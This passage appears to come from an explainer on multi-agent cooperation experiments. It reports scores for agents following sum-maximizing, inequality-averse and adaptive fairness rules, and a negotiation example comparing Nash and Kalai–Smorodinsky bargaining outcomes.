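| First agent | Second agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| sum | sum | 0.82 |
| inequality-averse | inequality-averse | 0.95 |
| sum | inequality-averse | 0.12 |
| inequality-averse | sum | 0.92 |
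| sum | adaptive | 0.69 |
| adaptive | inequality-averse | 0.91 |
| adaptive | adaptive | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two mixed pairings. A likely reason is that the agent that maximized the sum mistook its partner's extra coins for cheating and punished the partner. With the roles reversed, the disadvantaged agent would not have tried to take extra coins, so its partner had no reason to punish it.

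The adaptive agents could follow either rule. If the partner's behavior fitted the other rule, an adaptive agent picked one of the two rules again at random. It punished only behavior that fitted neither rule. Replacing one agent in the failed pairing with an adaptive one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent the researchers replaced.

These experiments used simple games for two agents that knew each other's rewards, and the researchers did not train agents on the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. They also studied separate systems that have to cooperate, not groups sharing one assistant. The results still show that two parties can lose nearly everything even if each follows an impartial rule. The parties need to agree on a rule, or at least on how to respond when their rules differ.

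An inflexible partner can exploit an adaptable agent, because an agent willing to follow either rule ends up following whichever one its partner insists on. Suppose A and B each send an agent to negotiate over P, Q and R. If A's agent accepts only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B's agent adapts, A gets 6.52 instead of the 6 it would get under the Nash solution. If B's agent accepts only the Nash solution and A's agent adapts, B gets 3 instead of the 2.61 it would get under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If both agents refuse to adapt, both groups get 0. The groups can avoid this contest by agreeing on a rule before either trains an agent.
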